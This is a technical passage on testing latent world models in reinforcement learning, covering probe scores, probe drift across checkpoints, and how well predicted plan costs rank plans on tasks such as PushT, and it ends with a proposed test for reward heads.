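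An agent can play well even when probes of its features score poorly. Anand and colleagues probed the features of their trained agents and found an average F1 of 0.27 over 22 games, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network. The Breakout agent's features scored 0.23, although the agent averaged about 580 points per game. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they suggest that an agent may need much less than a full list of game variables, or may encode them in a form that linear probes can't decode.

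The presence of a variable shows even less, because the head may not use it. Suppose a CoinRun latent state has a component c that is 1 when the agent touches the coin and a component p that is 1 at the right-hand end. Linear probes would read both perfectly, but a head that outputs 0.1c + 0.9p would depend almost entirely on position and produce exactly the predictions in the earlier CoinRun example. The probes would not reveal this dependence, but altering the inputs and measuring the head's output would.

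The probe can also learn the wrong feature. In ordinary CoinRun data, the agent touches the coin exactly when it reaches the right-hand end of the level. A probe for touching the coin would therefore still score 1 if the latent state contained only whether the agent had reached the end. Testing the probe on levels with the coin moved would show whether the latent state represents the coin at all.

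Probing for reward avoids the need to list game variables. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained encoders on Atari frames without rewards, then trained a linear probe to predict whether each state gave a reward. Across nine games, encoders whose probes predicted reward more accurately tended to produce better agents (p < 0.001). Each probe took about 10 minutes to train.

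One can check a reward head by training a new reward probe on the same latent states and comparing the two on held-out data. If the probe predicts reward much better, the latent state contains information that the head isn't using. If both do badly, the latent state may lack a necessary variable. If both do well, they may still be relying on the lamp above the exit rather than the exit itself, since they learned from the same mazes. Good scores also don't guarantee good control. In games like Breakout, a policy can succeed even when features are hard to decode, and two world models with nearly equal probe scores can differ greatly in how well they support planning.

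### Fixed and refitted probes during training

An encoder can move a variable to a different place in latent space without losing it. You can detect this by training a probe on an early checkpoint and keeping its weights. At each later checkpoint, you re-encode the same recorded observations, score the old probe on the new latent states, and train a new probe on them.

| Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
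|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | Stays accurate | The encoding has hardly changed |
| Becomes inaccurate | Stays accurate | The encoding has moved, but the information remains |
| Becomes inaccurate | Becomes inaccurate | The encoder has lost the information or made it harder to read |

In the earlier example of an encoder that swaps +1 and −1, the fixed probe would get every sign wrong. If both values are equally common, its mean squared error is 4 and the variance is 1, so R² falls from 1 to −3. A refitted probe would score 1 again.

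*MetaOthello* (2026) shows that two encodings of the same kind of information can look very different. It studied transformers trained on more than one variant of the board game Othello, using separate probes for the board state in each variant. For one pair of variants, the similarity between the two sets of probe weights was 0.03, the same as for random probes. After a rotation that aligned the two sets as closely as possible, it was 0.98. Random probes reached 0.68 after the same alignment, so an aligned similarity means little without that baseline. The paper compared two games in one model, but the same alignment could be used on probes from two checkpoints.

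A change in how the encoder represents a variable is harmless if the reward head adapts to it, which can be checked by measuring the head's error on the re-encoded observations. If the refitted probe stays accurate while that error rises, the head has probably failed to adapt or has started to depend on something else. If the refitted probe can no longer recover a variable that determines reward but the head's error stays low, the head may be using a substitute that correlates with reward in those observations, so a counterfactual test is needed.

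These comparisons need a fixed set of recorded observations, because new ones would change the scores even if the encoder stayed the same. But the recorded observations come from older policies, and an encoder could preserve a variable in them while losing it in the states that the current policy visits. One can check for this loss by running the same two probes on a second set of observations, collected by the current policy and encoded with both the old and the new checkpoint.

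## Equal probe scores and unequal planning success on the PushT task

Probes test whether a latent state contains the right variables. A planner compares candidate plans by a score calculated from their predicted latent states, so it also needs that score to rank the plans correctly. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in the same world models in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. Models with nearly equal probe scores differed greatly in how often their plans worked.

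The main task was PushT, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block until the scene matches a goal image. An attempt succeeds if the combined distance of the agent and the block from their goal positions is under 20 units and the block's angle is within 20° of the goal's.

### Planning by distance to a goal

The models are versions of LeWM, one of the world models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed. It has no reward head. The planner encodes the goal image as a latent state z_g and gives each plan the cost

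c = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan. It searches for a low-cost plan with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw 300 random sequences of 25 actions.
2. Predict the latent state at the end of each sequence.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
4. Fit a new distribution to the elites, draw 300 sequences from it and return to step 2, for 30 rounds in total.

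The agent carries out the resulting plan and then plans again. It has 50 steps to reach the goal, enough for two plans.

### What the probes missed

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary LeWM to three versions trained with extra losses. An inverse-action loss makes the network predict the action that led from one latent state to the next. A goal-action loss makes it predict the demonstrated action from the current latent state and a later one. The planner never uses these predictions, so the losses can help only by changing the encoder and the dynamics.

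The table gives the R² of linear probes for the simulator's state, the last action and the action towards a goal. Success rates are averages over 150 attempts.

| Variant | Extra losses | State | Action | Goal action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | None | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | Inverse action | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | Both, plus stand-ins for reward and value | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
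| DA-LeWM | Both | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |

No probe score differs by more than 0.03 between variants, while planning success ranges from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probes did detect an outright failure in a fifth variant, which lacked the loss that keeps latent states spread out. Its state probe had an R² of −6.14, and the planner succeeded only 2% of the time. The highest cost among random plans was only about 0.5% above the lowest, which gave the planner almost no basis for choosing between them.

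A latent state can contain all the information needed to compare plans and still lead the planner to choose the worse one. Suppose the aim is to end as close as possible to the goal on a flat surface, and the encoder stores the position (x, y) as (x, 10y). A linear probe can recover x and y perfectly. If one plan ends 3 units from the goal along x and another ends 1 unit away along y, the second is better. But their latent distances are 3 and 10, so a planner that minimizes latent distance chooses the first.

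A trained reward head could correct this fault by giving the second coordinate less weight. But Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally, so the encoder has to have the right geometry. The extra losses seem to have improved that geometry. The rank correlation between action size and the size of the resulting change in the latent state was −0.03 in LeWM, 0.38 with the inverse-action loss and 0.43 in DA-LeWM.

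### Comparing the order of 64 plans

To test the order directly, Wang and colleagues took 30 pairs of start and goal states from held-out demonstrations. For each pair, they drew 64 random plans, calculated each plan's latent cost, and ran the plan in the simulator to get its real cost, the distance between the final and goal states. Rank agreement is the Spearman correlation between the two costs, averaged over the 30 pairs. It is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

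With n plans and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a plan's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five plans:

| Plan | Latent cost | Real cost | Latent rank | Real rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 90 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 60 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so rank agreement is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The planner would choose A, which is only the third-best plan.

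On PushT, rank agreement was 0.280 for LeWM and between 0.410 and 0.420 for the other three variants, a difference that didn't show up in the probe scores. But rank agreement doesn't explain most of the differences in success. Inverse-only had an agreement of 0.420 and succeeded 64.0% of the time, while DA-LeWM had 0.412 and succeeded 92.7% of the time. A second DA-LeWM model, with three times the weight on the goal-action loss, had the highest agreement, 0.448, but a slightly lower success rate of 89.3%.

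Some of this is noise, because agreement varied between start–goal pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.2, which gives an average over 30 pairs a standard error of about 0.04. The choice of pairs also matters. LeWM's agreement on random plans was 0.280 in this test and 0.403 on 15 pairs in another, so scores from different sets of pairs can't be compared reliably.

The real cost is also a poor guide to success, because it adds up squared errors in position, angle and velocity without weighting them. A plan whose only error is a block rotated 90° from its target has a cost of 1.57, the angle in radians, and fails. A plan with the right angle but a position error of 15 units has a cost of 15 and succeeds. A model could therefore get better at turning the block correctly while its rank agreement stays almost the same.

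### Agreement as the search narrows

The planner uses random plans only in its first round, so Wang and colleagues measured agreement again at the start, middle and end of the search, using 15 pairs. The last row covers only the 30 elites of the final round.

| Stage | LeWM | Inverse-only | All-heads | DA-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plans | 0.403 | 0.523 | 0.515 | 0.536 |
| Middle of the search | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.253 |
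| Final elites | 0.036 | −0.089 | −0.010 | −0.011 |

The extra losses clearly improved how well the models ranked random plans. Most of that advantage had disappeared by the middle of the search, and at the end none of the models ranked its elite plans noticeably better than chance.

The five-plan example has the same pattern. Agreement is 0.6 over all five plans because the model correctly ranks A, B and C above D and E, but it is −0.5 among A, B and C alone. A model can therefore separate good plans from terrible ones and still be unable to find the best plan.

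Much of the fall comes from the narrower spread of real costs. Suppose the real costs of random plans have a standard deviation of 10, and the model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. The ordinary correlation between real and predicted costs is then 10/√(10² + 20²) ≈ 0.45. If the search narrows the spread of real costs to 2 and the errors stay as large, the correlation falls to about 0.10. The model is as accurate as before, but the real costs now differ by much less than its errors. The search also selects plans for their low predicted cost, so it tends to collect plans whose costs the model underestimates.

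Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the order must be right. Suppose the encoder turns a real distance of 1 into a latent distance between μ and L, and the predicted final latent state is off by at most ε. Plan i is then certain to rank ahead of plan j if

μ · (real cost of j) > L · (real cost of i) + 2ε

With μ = 1, L = 2 and ε = 5, a plan with a real cost of 10 is certain to rank ahead of another plan only if the other plan's real cost is above 30. Random plans may well differ that much, but the elite plans probably don't.

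The fall isn't always so complete. In Reacher, LeWM's agreement was 0.468 on random plans and still 0.220 among the elites.

### When a wrong order among the best plans matters

DA-LeWM succeeded 92.7% of the time although its agreement among the elites was about zero. The order of the elites affects the outcome only if some of them fail, and a correlation doesn't show whether any do.

*D-JEPA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also recorded success and failure. It compared each plan's predicted latent cost with the latent cost of its real outcome, so the comparison doesn't measure faults in the distance itself. On PushT, the agreement between the two costs for LeWM was 0.90 over all candidate plans but 0.11 among the four it ranked highest. Those four included both successes and failures in 34 of 96 starting positions. When one of these successes was paired with a failure from the same position,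 LeWM ranked the failure higher 49.0% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Even so, it chose a failing plan when a successful one was available in only 8 of the 96 positions.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, studied which prediction errors change the planner's choice. They took 128 plans from the final round of each search, ran them in the simulator, and had every model rank the same plans. If each model had ranked plans from its own search instead, the ranking might have been harder for a better model if its search had found nearly equal plans.

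Adding the same amount to every plan's predicted cost, or multiplying every cost by the same positive factor, doesn't change which plan is chosen. The error that remains after shifting and rescaling the predicted costs to best fit the true costs can reorder the plans. If predicted and true costs have a positive correlation ρ, the size of this remaining error relative to the spread of true costs is √(1 − ρ²). The EPIC distance also depends on a Pearson correlation, but here the correlation is computed across whole plans from the same state.

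Further training cut the squared prediction error by 23% both for the model DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWM on Cube, where a robot must move a cube. For DINO-WM, it also cut the remainder by 19% and closed 57% of the gap between the chosen plans and those the planner would have chosen with perfect predictions. For LeWM, the remainder fell by only 3%, and the choice of plans didn't detectably improve. Over 18 combinations of model, task and training method, improvement in plan choice had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the cut in the remainder and 0.61 with the cut in squared error. The difference between these correlations is uncertain because the 18 cases come from only six pairs of model and task. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) similarly reports that, across training runs, one-step validation error was essentially uncorrelated with control success, while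 a measure of accuracy on states the planner could reach tracked success.

### Plans with the same outcome

Rank agreement can only be measured when plans have different outcomes. In Wang and colleagues' Cube task, random plans often failed to touch the cube, and sometimes 63 of the 64 had exactly the same real cost. If all 64 costs are equal, the correlation is undefined.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) ranked 64 plans in each of 30 scenes. On an easy task where the outcomes differed widely, agreement was 0.84 for LeWM with added inverse-action losses and −0.02 without them. On a harder task, the plans moved the object by a median of only 2.6 pixels, and agreement for the model with the added losses was 0.12. That low figure is weak evidence about the model, because the plans' outcomes barely differed.

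The same problem would affect a reward head in a sparse-reward task. If no candidate plan reaches a reward, all the real returns are equal, so the test has to start from states closer to the reward.

### How far the PushT results apply to reward heads

These experiments use a fixed distance as the cost, so they provide no direct evidence about a trained reward head. Wang and colleagues list learned rewards as an open question.

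The all-heads variant learned to predict a stand-in for reward calculated from the simulator's state, and the reward probe used the same target. The formula was meant to measure the block's distance from its goal, but it read the wrong coordinates. If the state lists its variables in the order the paper gives, the formula used the agent's position and treated one of the block's coordinates as an angle. A probe that predicted this number well would show nothing about the reward for moving the block. The lower success of all-heads compared with DA-LeWM also does not show that predicting reward harms planning.

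Each variant also had only one training run, so some of the differences in success could come from the initial weights. The large differences appeared in models trained for a single pass through the data. After ten passes, DA-LeWM succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 96% for LeWM.

### The nearest published test of predicted reward

*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks plans with a trained reward model. A fixed policy for several cooperating agents proposes eight plans, a world model adds up the predicted rewards over at most eight steps, and the agents carry out the first action of the best plan. In 23 of 30 settings, this earned more reward than picking one of the eight plans at random.

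They also compared predicted and real returns on recorded stretches of play. The average rank correlation was 0.81 over eight steps and 0.65 over 16. But these stretches began in different states, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Suppose half of them start in good states and all of those earn more than the other half. A model that predicts one return for every good start and a lower one for every bad start would have a rank correlation of about 0.87, although it couldn't choose between two plans from the same state. A more relevant result is that in all five settings where they could restore the simulator to the same state, choosing by predicted return lost less than choosing at random.

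All the candidates came directly from the fixed policy, without repeated rounds of selection, so the results don't show whether agreement would fall as a search concentrated on plans with high predicted reward.

### A proposed test for a reward head

No published study seems to have followed a reward head's rank agreement through the stages of a search. The following test is a proposal that combines the methods above:

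1. Save simulator states from the current policy's episodes, together with the observations that led to them, and encode each sequence to get the latent state.
2. Run the planner from each latent state and keep 64 candidate plans from the first, middle and last rounds. For a Dreamer-style agent, which has no such search, sample the plans from early, middle and late versions of the actor.
3. For each plan, add up the discounted rewards the head predicts in the imagined rollout. Leave out the critic.
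4. Restore the simulator, carry out the same actions and add up the real rewards with the same discount.
5. Calculate rank agreement separately for each starting state and stage, then average over the starting states. Also report the spread of real returns and the difference between the best plan's real return and the chosen plan's.

With 30 starting states and plans of 25 steps, each stage takes 48,000 simulator steps.

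Comparing plans that start from the same state avoids the problem with recorded stretches of play. Adding a constant to every predicted reward also doesn't change the plans' ranking, as long as they are all the same length.

The 1,000-state example shows why both the stages and the loss in step 5 matter. Each plan in it is to stay in one state, and the head is wrong only in the false state, where it predicts the highest return.

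| Stage | Candidate plans | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 states, without the false one | 1 |
| Random | 64 states, including the false one | About 0.90 |
| Middle | Rewarding states and the false state | −1 |
| Final | Only the false state | Undefined |

A random set of 64 states includes the false state only about 6% of the time. When it does, and the set also has six rewarding states, agreement is still about 0.90, even though the planner would choose the false state and lose the entire return. Midway through the search, the predicted returns rank the candidates in exactly the reverse of their real order. At the end, every candidate has the same predicted return and a real return of 0, so comparing the chosen plan with the other candidates shows no loss. The test should therefore also compare it with the best plan from earlier stages.

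A version of Lu and colleagues' bound limits this loss. Suppose that multiplying every predicted return by the same positive number and adding the same constant brings each prediction within δ of the candidate's real return. The chosen plan's real return is then at least its adjusted prediction minus δ. The best plan's real return is at most its own adjusted prediction plus δ, and that prediction is no higher than the chosen plan's, because the chosen plan has the highest prediction. The chosen plan's real return is therefore at most 2δ below the best candidate's. The bound doesn't cover plans outside the candidate set.

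If agreement is low, ranking the plans by the head's predictions on their real observations can help locate the fault, as it can with a return gap. Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison using latent distances. Before further training, wrong choices that perfect predictions would have avoided occurred in 28% to 94% of starting states, depending on the model and task. Wrong choices caused by the distance itself occurred in at most 20%.

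The planner's full score also needs testing if it contains more than reward. In LunarLander, Smolyanskiy and Shock multiplied each predicted reward by 0.2 and subtracted 2.5 times the predicted chance that the episode had ended. A reward head could rank the plans correctly, and the planner could still choose the wrong one because of the penalty for ending.

Their results are also a reason not to rely on this test alone. They measured how optimistic the planner was about its plans and how far those plans were from the training data. Neither measure distinguished the training runs in which landings kept succeeding from those in which the success rate collapsed. They didn't compare the real returns of several candidate plans from the same state, so rank agreement might have done better. But each plan covered only 25 steps, while a landing took several hundred, so small errors in successive choices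 could add up to a crash that no single set of plans would reveal.
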